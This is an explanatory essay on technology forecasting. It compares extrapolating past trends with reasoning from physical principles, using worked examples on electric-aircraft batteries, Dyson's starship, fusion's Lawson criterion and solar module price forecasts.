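# Trend extrapolation and arguments from principle in judging whether a technology is feasible

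## What does it mean to judge a technology feasible?

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and processes people will be able to make, how well these will work, and when. It became a discipline after the Second World War, mainly because the United States government wanted to know which fields would matter militarily. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) suggests that the modern form began with *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report for the Army Air Forces from a committee under Theodore von Karman. Much of this work depends on first judging that a technology is feasible, and people usually defend that judgement in one of two ways. Some extend a past trend of improvement until it reaches the level the project needs. Others reason from physical law and well-tested engineering models about what any design could do.

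Aircraft designers disagree about whether an airliner can fly 1,000 kilometres on batteries and, if so, when. A forecaster who works from the trend looks up how much energy a kilogram of battery stored in each past year, finds steady growth, and extends that growth to the year when batteries would store as much as the aircraft needs.

To judge whether a battery-powered aircraft could fly 1,000 kilometres, an engineer working from principles starts with the forces on it. In level flight the wings support the whole weight, and the drag is a fraction of that weight that depends on the aircraft's shape and speed. Drag times distance gives the energy for the trip. The battery has to supply that energy, plus the losses in the motors and a reserve for diversions. Because the battery adds to the weight, each extra tonne of it adds less range than the one before. Range therefore depends on the energy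 in each kilogram of battery, the battery's share of the total weight, the aerodynamic quality of the airframe and the efficiency of the drive. From these the engineer can work out how much energy per kilogram the flight requires, and can ask whether any known battery chemistry could store that much. The answer may be yes, no or conditional, but it does not include a date.

### Three senses of "feasible"

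These two people may only sound as if they disagree, because "feasible" has at least three meanings in such arguments.

In the weakest sense, a technology is feasible if no known law of nature rules it out. A battery-powered airliner seems feasible in this sense. *Feasibility Study of an All-Electric 150 Passenger Aircraft* (Zilliac, Bowles and colleagues, 2024), from NASA's Ames Research Center, presents a conceptual design with a range of 840 nautical miles, about 1,560 kilometres. The design depends on a future battery cell much better than today's.

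In a stronger sense, a technology is feasible only if there is a path to it from the tools people have now. The usual example of something that may be consistent with physical law but lack such a path is molecular manufacturing, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build objects with atomic precision. According to a book review on the website Fourmilab, critics struggled to find any law of physics that Drexler's systems would break, and people increasingly accepted that such systems, once built, could copy themselves. The review is sympathetic, but it acknowledges that the route from present-day fabrication to the first such system was unclear.

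Investors and ministries usually have the strongest sense of "feasible" in mind, that a technology will be good enough or cheap enough by a given date. A single number is seldom enough to judge this. *Aerospace Battery Requirements* (2026), from the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), sets out several requirements for a battery used on short regional flights, even with a gas turbine on board to extend the range. The pack must store enough energy for its weight and recharge at a rate that would fill it in about twelve minutes. For a fully electric regional aircraft, ATI assumes eight flights a day, or roughly 3,000 charging cycles a year. Safety standards also require containing the damage when several cells overheat together. A battery could store enough energy and still charge too slowly. Some of these requirements can also be traded against each other, since an airline can accept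 a shorter-lived pack if replacements are cheap.

A 150-seat battery airliner will not be in service by 2030, although one would break no known law of physics. ATI expects even near-term applications, such as electric motors that move an aircraft around the airport, to reach the market only in the mid to late 2030s.

A technology that is good enough by 2040 in this sense must also be reachable, and a reachable technology must be permitted by physical law. Evidence that a law forbids a technology therefore settles all three questions about feasibility, while evidence that the law permits it settles only one. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* traces experts' dismissals of heavier-than-air flight and of flight to the Moon to mistaking the limits of current technology for the limits of the possible. Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they conclude that a technology is coming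 soon because no law forbids it.

### The terms of the argument

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values, without modelling what causes them. Leaving out the causes means that a forecaster needs little more than a series of measurements, but it is also the method's main weakness. The National Research Council distinguishes extrapolation from causal models and expert judgement, and warns that it becomes harder when the forces behind the past trend change. A forecaster who has not modelled those forces may learn of the change only when new measurements come in.

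An argument from principles draws a conclusion about feasibility from physical laws, theorems or well-tested engineering models. It can argue for possibility or impossibility. A possibility argument has to show only that at least one design would work, even a clumsy one. The argument for the NASA airliner is of this kind, but it is conditional because the design works only if someone can make the cell. An impossibility argument is much harder to make because it has to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet.

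An impossibility argument may apply to only one version of a technology. Venkat Viswanathan, a mechanical engineer who studies aircraft batteries, told the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal that lithium-ion batteries would probably top out at around 400–500 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg, a measure of energy stored per unit of weight), less than a typical regional airliner would need. This is a respectable impossibility argument about lithium-ion, although it rests on a projected maximum rather than a theorem. It would fail if extended to batteries in general, and Viswanathan does not extend it that far. He names lithium with fluorinated carbon as a chemistry with more potential.

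A project's feasibility threshold is the level of some measurable quantity, such as cost, energy density or error rate, at which the project becomes workable. The level the airliner needs is one example.

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea or newly discovered effect that makes possible a method absent from the earlier data. A practical aircraft battery could count as one if it worked on a different principle from lithium-ion cells and so avoided their limit. Slightly improving the electrode in a lithium-ion cell would not count, because the record the forecaster is extending already consists of such small improvements.

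### Exponential growth and logarithmic scales

Many of the curves that technology forecasters extend are exponential, meaning the quantity grows by a fixed percentage in each period. A National Academies report on electric aircraft puts the recent growth of battery energy density at 8 percent a year. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows at this rate reaches 108 after one year and 116.6 after two, because the second 8 percent applies to 108. It reaches about 200 after nine years, 400 after eighteen and 800 after twenty-seven. If it gained a fixed 8 units a year instead, it would reach 316 after twenty-seven years.

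On ordinary graph paper, the early part of an exponential curve looks almost flat, and the last stretch takes up most of the page. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. The scale plots each number's logarithm, which is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 200 is about 2.3, and that of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying a number by a given factor always adds the same amount to its logarithm. Growth of 8 percent a year adds about 0.033 to the logarithm each year, so the points fall on a straight line. After thirty years the additions total about 1, which means a tenfold increase. A cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year also gives a straight line, sloping downwards.

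Straight trend lines on a logarithmic plot are easy to extend, but they can mislead a newcomer in two ways. A gap that looks small on the plot may be a factor of two or three in the quantity itself. And a short enough stretch of almost any smooth curve looks straight, even one that is about to level off.

### Whether and when

A design that works under known physical law would also have worked in 1900, when nobody could have built it. Drexler accepts this in what he calls exploratory engineering. A passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaving aside the time-bound results of human action. The NASA study's result doesn't depend on the date either, since a cell of the assumed quality would make the aircraft work in whatever year someone produced it.

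Trends have the opposite defect, because a fitted line has a value for every future year, whether or not any material could have that value. The Driven's *Electric planes will be limited to short range flights in near future* (2022) gives 250 Wh/kg for the best lithium-ion batteries. If that figure grew by 8 percent a year without end, it would match jet fuel, at 12,000 Wh/kg, after about fifty years. It would pass Viswanathan's ceiling for lithium-ion long before that, with no change in the trend's growth rate at the ceiling.

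Principles mostly bear on whether a technology is feasible and trends on when it will be, so a dated forecast usually needs both. Principles set the threshold the technology must reach, and the forecast date is when the curve drawn from the data reaches it. Principles can also reveal a ceiling below that threshold. If Viswanathan is right about both the ceiling for lithium-ion batteries and what a typical regional airliner needs, the lithium-ion trend gives no date for a battery that could power one, however good the data are. The forecaster would have to predict when a different kind of battery will be good enough, and the lithium-ion record is poor evidence for that.

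The strength of this conclusion depends on the threshold, and published thresholds differ widely. *Battery Performance Metrics for Large Electric Passenger Aircraft* (de Vries, Wolleswinkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the literature puts the minimum at 500 to 1,000 Wh/kg, while recent design studies achieve attractive flight ranges with considerably less. Three of the paper's five authors work for Elysian Aircraft, which is developing such an aeroplane, so they have an interest in a low figure. However, they are arguing only that such an aeroplane is possible, and other engineers can check the design. *Batteries for Electric Aircraft* (Viswanathan) puts the average requirement for regional aircraft at 600 Wh/kg. ATI puts the requirement at more than 1,000 Wh/kg for full electrification but only more than 400 for short flights with the turbine on board, and describes its figures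 as model-based estimates that remain highly uncertain.

These documents make different assumptions about route, reserves, payload and airframe, although the physics is the same, and a threshold "from principles" always depends on some such choices. The figures are also not directly comparable, because NASA's refers to bare cells and ATI's to the complete installed pack, which stores less energy per kilogram than the cells inside it.

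This division of labour has exceptions. Forecasting what a battery pack will cost in 2035 requires a trend curve but no threshold. In other cases the threshold is a market price, and physics has little to do with where it lies. A solar plant, for example, becomes worth building once its electricity is cheaper than the alternative. A sound argument that a technology is impossible also answers the question of when it will arrive, since it implies that it never will.

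### Inside views, outside views and expert opinion

The distinction between trend extrapolation and arguments from principle resembles the one psychologists of forecasting draw between the outside and inside views, but they are not the same. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case at hand, while one taking the outside view ignores those details and asks how similar cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blames overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Trend extrapolation is like the outside view in that both use statistics, and arguments from principle are like the inside view in that both consider how a thing works.

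A forecast from past data can still take the inside view, as Kahneman's founding example shows. He recalls in McKinsey Quarterly that he and some colleagues tried to estimate when they would finish a textbook they were writing. They extrapolated from the number of chapters they planned and the time the first two had taken. This was the inside view because all the data came from their own project. To take the outside view, they would have had to ask how long other textbook teams had needed.

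People have since come to use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed the things he had heard people call by each name. Trend extrapolation was on both lists, though on the inside list it came with an argument for extending that particular trend. He holds that the outside view originally meant reference-class forecasting, which takes the probability of an event from its frequency in similar past situations, and that other methods now benefit undeservedly from its good reputation. One commenter replied that the loose usage still tracks a real distinction, since outside reasoning is based on patterns and inside reasoning on mechanisms. That distinction is close to the one between trends and principles, but the original one is not, because an argument from principle can also be made without the details of a case. An engineer who rejects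 a perpetual-motion machine by appeal to the conservation of energy ignores the machine's details as completely as any statistician would.

The difference matters when advice about one contrast is applied to the other. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association endorsed reference-class forecasting and told planners never to rely solely on civil engineering for project forecasts. The endorsement was based on a study of errors in forecasting demand for public works. Errors in predicting how many people will use a railway are no reason to doubt engineers' judgment about whether its bridges will stand.

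The contrast between statistical methods and expert opinion is a separate one, about where a forecast's inputs come from. An expert who names a year may be extending a curve by eye, reasoning from chemistry or guessing. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast for energy technologies against the values observed in 2019. The models captured those values better than the experts, and their median forecasts were closer, although all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that past reviews found many expert forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

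This is good evidence against asking experts for a cost in a given year when a decent data series exists, but it isn't evidence against arguments from principle. Meng and colleagues assessed experts' cost forecasts, a task that trend extrapolation suits. Errors in those forecasts don't show how far to trust a chemist on the most energy a lithium-ion cell could ever hold.

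## How does a growth curve give a date for crossing a threshold?

To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster needs the level of the quantity today, the level the project requires, and the rate of growth. Suppose the quantity now stands at Q₀ and grows exponentially. After t years it will stand at Q₀ × e^(rt), where e is the constant 2.718 and r is the yearly log growth rate, the amount that the quantity's natural logarithm (ln, the logarithm to base e) gains each year. Setting this equal to the required level Q* and taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

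t = ln(Q* / Q₀) / r

Growth of 8 percent a year means r = ln 1.08, or about 0.077. For a cost that has to fall, the forecaster inverts the ratio and uses the rate of decline. The time needed is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, so closing a hundredfold gap takes twice as long as closing a tenfold one.

### The battery airliner

To turn the energy balance for level flight into a formula, write the drag as the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, a measure of how good the airframe is. The battery's mass is a fraction of the aircraft's, so the aircraft's mass cancels and leaves

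required specific energy = range × g / (efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio × battery mass fraction)

Specific energy is energy per kilogram, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For an aircraft that is 30 percent battery by mass, with an efficiency of 0.8 and a lift-to-drag ratio of 18, a range of 1,000 kilometres requires a specific energy of 2.27 million joules per kilogram, or about 630 Wh/kg.

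The Driven's 2022 figure for the best lithium-ion batteries was 250 Wh/kg, and the National Academies put recent growth at 8 percent a year. The threshold is 2.5 times the 2022 figure. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.5 (0.92) by that of 1.08 (0.077) gives 12 years, so the curve crosses the threshold in 2034.

That date is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The calculation covers only cruising flight, and a reserve for another 300 kilometres would raise the requirement to 820 Wh/kg and push the date to 2037. The starting figure may also be too high if it refers to bare cells. If casing and cooling took up a fifth of the pack's weight, the pack would start at 200 Wh/kg, and that alone would delay the date by three years. A better airframe, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and 40 percent of the mass in batteries, would lower the requirement to about 430 Wh/kg and bring the date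 forward to 2029.

The curve also crosses Viswanathan's projected ceiling for lithium-ion between 2028 and 2031, so if he is right, the 2034 date depends on another chemistry replacing lithium-ion in time.

### How errors in the inputs become errors in the date

If a quantity grows exponentially at a continuous rate r per year, and the true threshold is k times higher than the forecaster thought, the crossing comes ln(k)/r years later than forecast. The delay is the same whether the forecaster expected the crossing in five years or fifty, but doubling r halves it.

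| Yearly log growth rate | Delay if the true threshold is 1.5 times higher | 2 times higher | 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| 0.10 | 4 years | 7 years | 23 years |
| 0.50 | under 1 year | 1.4 years | 4.6 years |

A tenfold error in the threshold therefore shifts the date by 23 years at a log rate of 0.10 (roughly 10 percent a year), but by under 5 years at a log rate of 0.50 (65 percent a year). At 50 percent a year, the shift is 5.7 years. Someone forecasting a fast-growing quantity can be badly wrong about what the project needs and still get a reasonably accurate date. Batteries improve more slowly, so estimating the threshold deserves most of the effort. Most published minimums for large electric aircraft span a factor of two, which at 8 percent a year is a difference of nine years.

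An error in the growth rate, by contrast, multiplies the wait. If battery growth slows to 4 percent a year, the wait grows from 12 years to nearly 24. Such an error hardly matters when the goal is close, but when the goal is a century away, even a small one can outweigh everything else.

### Time or cumulative production

So far the horizontal axis has been time. Moore's law, the best-known trend of this kind, originally stated that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a log growth rate of 0.35. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work with a generalised version in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially at a rate of its own:

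cost = A × e^(−mt)

The main alternative puts cumulative production, the number of units ever made, on the horizontal axis. This is Wright's law, or the experience curve:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and each doubling of it multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), called the progress ratio. A progress ratio of 0.8 means that every doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Theodore Wright published this idea in a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, where labour costs fell as workers gained experience. Forecasters now go well beyond his claim by applying the law to whole industries whose designs keep changing.

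Moore's law and Wright's law often give the same date. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer explains why in *Patterns of technological evolution* (2009). If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = e^(at), and cost falls exponentially, y = e^(−bt), as in Moore's law, then eliminating t gives y = x^(−b/a), which is Wright's law. As long as production keeps growing at a steady percentage, the two are hard to tell apart from data, so *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calls them "not necessarily incompatible". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both on past data and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

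Wright's law and extrapolation over time give different dates when production growth changes. Take a technology with a progress ratio of 0.8 whose cost has to fall by a factor of three. If cumulative production grows by 30 percent a year, the cost falls by about 8 percent a year and crosses the threshold in 13 years. If production growth then drops to 15 percent, Wright's law gives 24 years, while extrapolation over time still gives 13. If Wright's law describes the cause, a government can bring the date forward by buying more units early. If progress comes with time regardless of production, buying early only means paying a higher price.

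A date from Wright's law is also very sensitive to the progress ratio. A threefold fall in cost takes a 14-fold increase in cumulative production at a ratio of 0.75, a 30-fold increase at 0.8 and more than a 100-fold increase at 0.85. Farmer reproduces estimates that breaking even with coal would take an investment of $30 billion at 0.75, $60 billion at 0.8 and $300 billion at 0.85. His slides also show two progress ratios for photovoltaics alone, 0.74 and 0.83, which cover most of that range.

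### The shape of the curve

The crossing-date formula assumes exponential growth, but a forecaster could draw other curves through the same points. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science* about human population, compares three curves. In all three, a population *N* grows at a rate *a* × *N* per year, but they differ in what happens to *a* as *N* rises.

If a stays constant, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If a falls in a straight line as N rises, growth follows a logistic curve, an S shape that climbs almost exponentially at first and levels off at a ceiling. Logistic curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well, because crowding makes it harder for each individual to survive and reproduce. If a rises with N, growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches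 infinity at a finite date.

Forecasters cannot tell an exponential from a logistic curve using early data, because the two are nearly identical at first. The logistic lies below the exponential that matches its beginning by a fraction equal to the quantity's current value divided by its ceiling. The gap is therefore 1 percent when the quantity is at 1 percent of its ceiling, and 10 percent when it is at a tenth. If the measurements scatter by 10 percent, as they easily can in technology data, a forecaster at that point sees a straight line on a logarithmic plot whichever curve the quantity is following.

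The dates can still be far apart. Suppose the initial log growth rate is 0.08 per year and the project needs nine times the present level. An exponential reaches that level in 27 years. A logistic with a ceiling at ten times the present level takes 55 years, and one with a ceiling at eight times never reaches it. A forecaster can try to estimate the ceiling from the data, but until growth has visibly slowed, the only evidence is a slight bend in the curve, which a wide range of ceilings fit about equally well. At this stage, a ceiling derived from chemistry or physics, like the one Viswanathan proposes for lithium-ion, is more useful than one estimated by curve fitting.

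Von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois chose the hyperbola for human beings. Flies compete, they reasoned, but people communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The best fit had k = 0.99 and K = 179 billion, and it put t₀, the date of infinite population, at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. This is the date in the paper's full title, Friday, 13 November 2026. The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years. As a further check, "Doomsday" calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the same date to within 30 years from the evidence available in his time.

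The curve continued to fit for decades after the paper was published. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway from publication to the predicted doomsday, world population was above the curve. It later fell far below it. For the start of 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. To stay on the hyperbola, the population growth rate would have had to rise from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1994 and 14 percent in 2020.

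Von Foerster and colleagues wrote tongue in cheek, and their date was conditional on growth continuing as before. They wanted people to think about controlling the birth rate. But the example is useful because their forecast would have passed most of the usual checks: the data series was long, the fit was close and the forecast held for a generation. The margin of 5.5 years showed how precisely the data determined t₀ if the hyperbola was the right curve, with no allowance for the hyperbola being wrong. The one check that would have caught the error was to ask whether the end point made sense, since an infinite population is impossible whatever the demographic data show. The formula also gives an absurd result when run backwards, as they acknowledged, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago.

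### Dyson's starship

The date can come from a trend in something other than the technology. In *Interstellar Transport* (1968), the physicist Freeman Dyson used economic growth to estimate when people would first send a ship to another star.

Dyson had worked on Orion, an American project for spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. He began with what physics and known materials would permit. His conservative design had a copper hemisphere 20 kilometres across, large enough to absorb the heat of a one-megaton hydrogen bomb without melting. It would carry a payload of a few million tons, such as a small town, at about 1,000 kilometres per second. The deuterium for its bombs would cost about one year's gross national product (GNP), which he took as roughly $600 billion. He thought the design was mainly useful for "proving feasibility in principle", and he did not expect anyone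 to build it.

In the optimistic design, a thin layer of the surface boils away at each blast and protects the structure behind it. The shock absorbers then limit each explosion to adding at most about 30 metres per second to the ship's speed, whatever the size of the bomb, because of the strength of materials such as steel and nylon. Some 300,000 bombs, one every three seconds for ten days, would bring the ship to around 10,000 kilometres per second. At that speed it would cover a parsec, or 3.3 light years, in a century, so reaching the nearest stars would take one or two lifetimes. Dyson put the cost at about $100 billion.

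Dyson wrote that no sane government would spend about $100 billion on a starship in 1968, when GNP was only a few times larger. The United States was, however, building Saturn V Moon rockets at about $100 million each, which he took as a measure of what a rich country will pay for a large and possibly foolish project. The starship costs a thousand times as much, so it becomes as affordable as a Saturn V once GNP has grown a thousandfold. At 4 percent growth a year, the crossing-date formula gives ln(1,000)/ln(1.04), or 176 years. Dyson rounded this to "about 200 years" and predicted that the first interstellar voyages would begin then, barring a catastrophe.

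The argument's physics has held up better than its growth rate. *An Interstellar Provocation* (2012), from the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, describes 4 percent growth as "sizzling" by later standards. At 2 percent a year, the same thousandfold growth takes 349 years, which moves the first launch from the 22nd century to the 24th.

The date also depends on the threshold, which no law of nature sets. In 2010 Richard Obousy, also a physicist, redid the calculation on the assumption that a country will build a starship once it costs no more than 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Gizmodo's *Costs of an Interstellar Probe* gives his results. With 2 percent growth from an American GDP of $14.6 trillion, a Dyson-class ship at $650 billion becomes affordable in 2085. The same method gives 2340 at the earliest for Daedalus, a much more expensive design. Obousy's date for Dyson's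 ship is earlier than Dyson's own, even though he assumed half the growth, because his threshold is higher. Dyson's threshold, the cost of a Saturn V, was about one six-thousandth of GNP on his figures, so the 1 percent rule is some 60 times more permissive. Combining that rule with Dyson's 4 percent growth gives a date of 2040.

The cost of the ship is just as uncertain. Centauri Dreams' *The Cost of Interstellar Flight* (2014) reports an estimate by Andreas Hein of $65 billion for a craft similar to Dyson's, a tenth of the figure Obousy used. At 2 percent growth, a tenfold drop in cost brings the date forward by 116 years, and by the 1 percent rule the United States could already have afforded such a ship. Hein's range of dates for an interstellar mission runs from the 21st century to the 24th and beyond, which seems about right given how uncertain the inputs are. All of these dates assume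 that the ship works, and economic growth is not evidence that it does. Dyson conceded that, because Orion never went ahead, "nobody can be sure if our schemes were sound".

### Fusion and the Lawson criterion

The threshold for nuclear fusion is much better justified. Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what any fusion reactor must achieve, whatever its design. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) go through his derivation in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

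Fusion reactions in a hot gas, or plasma, produce charged particles that heat it further, while the plasma loses energy by radiating X-rays. Both rates per unit volume are proportional to the square of the density, so density doesn't affect which is larger. Heating rises steeply with temperature, but radiation rises only with the square root of temperature. For deuterium and tritium, heating overtakes radiation at 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 50 million degrees. Below that temperature, fusion reactions cannot keep the plasma hot on their own, however well the machine insulates it.

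Real plasmas also lose heat in other ways, so temperature alone is not enough. Lawson showed that the energy gain, which is the energy released by fusion divided by the energy put in, depends on the temperature and on the density multiplied by the confinement time. The confinement time is roughly how long the plasma holds its heat. Multiplying temperature, density and confinement time gives the triple product, which people plot against the year. For magnetic machines, breakeven (a gain of 1) requires a triple product of roughly 10²¹ keV·s/m³ at temperatures of 20 to 27 keV.

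Early progress was fast. According to the data in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, the Soviet T-3 machine reached 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969. T-3 was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that holds the plasma with magnetic fields. The American tokamak TFTR reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in February 1995. That is a 40,000-fold increase in 26 years, a log growth rate of 0.41 per year. It is equivalent to doubling every 20 months, compared with about 24 months for Moore's law.

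A forecaster in early 1995 would have had a threshold from physics, a quarter-century of data and a remaining gap of only 27 percent. The formula gives breakeven in seven months. More than thirty years later, no tokamak has reached breakeven, and TFTR still holds the tokamak record for the triple product. Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* links the lack of new records after the early 2000s to the focus on ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹ for ITER in 2039, a value the old trend would have reached in 2000.

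The 1995 forecast would also have gone wrong because plasmas with the same triple product can have different gains. A higher temperature cannot make up for a lower density or confinement time. TFTR's record shot was at 43 keV, far above the most useful range, and its gain was only 0.16. The best tokamak gain, 0.63 at the European machine JET in 1997, came with a lower triple product. The triple product curve therefore put TFTR 27 percent short of the threshold when its gain was a factor of six short of breakeven.

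Breakeven came from a different method. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams at a target, imploding the small fuel capsule inside. Its gain rose from about 0.008 in September 2013 to about 0.03 in November 2019. Extending that growth gives a gain of 1 in 2036. NIF passed a gain of 1 in December 2022, when 2 megajoules of laser light released 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy.

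Most of that jump happened in 2021. The yield rose from 0.17 megajoules in February to 1.3 in August, when the hot centre of the fuel began to heat itself faster than it lost energy and the burn spread outwards. Lawson's analysis implies that something like this must happen once a plasma's self-heating exceeds its losses, but it doesn't give the year. An exponential fitted to the earlier shots doesn't account for it. A forecaster in 2019 could therefore have used physics to infer that the curve was likely to steepen near the threshold, and that 2036 was a poor guess if NIF could get close at all.

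The highest gain in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update is 4.13, from April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules. A report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), still gives that yield as the record. It also notes that the lasers draw far more energy than they deliver to the target, so NIF as a whole consumes more energy than it produces.

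The threshold for a power plant is much higher than breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical fusion energy probably needs a gain of at least 20 from magnetic machines and at least 100 from laser ones. ITER's *Fusion Energy* describes research as less than a factor of 10 away from the performance a power plant needs. Tokamaks would cover a factor of 10 in under six years at their pace from 1969 to 1995, but their pace since then has been zero, for which the formula gives no date. According to IFP, an American think tank, physicists were already joking in the 1970s that a reactor was always 20 years away.

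## How accurate have extrapolated technology trends been?

The crossing-date formula gives a single year but not how far off it is likely to be. Researchers estimate that error with hindcasts, in which they pick a past date, make a forecast using only the data available then, and compare it with what happened. One long cost series can supply hundreds of hindcasts.

Farmer and Lafond ran thousands of extrapolations. They started with 66 cost series, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 that had become cheaper at a statistically significant rate. These include transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, but 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals.

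In the model, the logarithm of each technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Every year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, whose typical size is the volatility. Transistors have a drift of −0.50 a year and a volatility of 0.24, compared with −0.07 and 0.06 for PVC plastic.

A forecaster who fits a trend line expects a price above the line to fall back to it. In a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest price and applies the drift from there. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk method gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

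For each hindcast, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and projected the price forward. Doing this from every possible starting year and for every horizon up to 20 years gave 6,391 forecasts. Five changes is very little data, but a short window allowed many more tests.

### How the errors grow

If costs follow a random walk with drift, the errors should grow in a predictable way. Let m be the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and τ the number of years ahead. The expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost, divided by the estimated volatility squared, is

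(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ is there because shocks accumulate. If the shocks are independent, their sum over ten years has ten times the variance of a single year's shock. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The term τ²/m comes from estimating the drift. The estimate is an average over m noisy changes, so it is slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that error every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, the error in the estimated drift contributes more to the forecast error than new shocks do.

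The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is included because the volatility is also estimated from the same few changes. It doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 but adds only 7 percent when m is 33.

With five changes, the formula gives a typical error of 1.5 times the volatility after one year, 7.7 times after ten and 14 times after twenty. For a product as steady as PVC, a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

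The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. In the corrected model, each year's change includes the drift, a new shock, and a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The corrected formula replaces τ + τ²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

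For long forecasts, this multiplies the squared error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), because each shock eventually moves the price by 1 + θ times its initial size. With θ = 0.63, the multiplier is 1.9.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. But this single value fitted nearly all of the 20 horizons well, which it could easily have failed to do, and the distribution of the errors had roughly the predicted shape. A weighted average of the θ values estimated from individual series was only 0.25, which the tests rejected. The higher value may therefore be compensating for another fault in the model.

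Many of the individual price forecasts were far off, but their errors were about as large as the model implied. The errors also shrank as the record length m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they should if each technology has a fairly constant drift.

Faster-improving technologies turned out to be noisier. A straight-line fit across the 53 series puts the volatility at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Dividing the error in the logarithm of the cost by the drift turns it into an approximate error in the crossing date. For a technology with a drift of −0.10 and the volatility the fit implies, the corrected formula gives these standard deviations, treating the volatility as known:

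| Forecast crossing | Error in the date, from 10 yearly changes | From 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years ahead | 3.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 years ahead | 5.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 20 years ahead | 10.0 years | 7.5 years |

The figures would be only about 17 percent lower for a technology improving five times as fast, because its volatility would be about four times as high. Faster improvement reduces the error in a predicted date from noise in the trend much less than it reduces the error from a mistaken threshold.

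### When would solar modules cost 30 cents a watt?

The price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes to forecast the price through 2030, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. They published a range of prices for each year, which can be used to estimate when the price will fall below a given level.

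For a threshold of $0.30 in 2013 dollars, the forecast crossing is in 2023, because the natural logarithm of 0.82/0.30 is 1.005 and dividing by 0.10 gives 10 years. The corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 0.73 for the log price after ten years, which corresponds to about 7 years in the crossing date. On the same assumptions, there was a 14 percent chance that the price would be below $0.30 in 2018 and a 25 percent chance that it would still be above $0.30 in 2030.

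The price seems to have crossed the threshold close to the forecast date, or a little before it. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives $0.38 for 2019 in that year's dollars, which is about $0.34 in 2013 dollars. A less reliable secondary source, Bergensia's *SDG7* (2025), gives $0.31, apparently for 2023, without a base year for the dollars. The price had already passed the threshold if these are 2023 dollars, but was still one cent above it if they are 2013 dollars. The forecast did well, but the test was not demanding, since any date from 2016 to 2030 would have been within one standard deviation.

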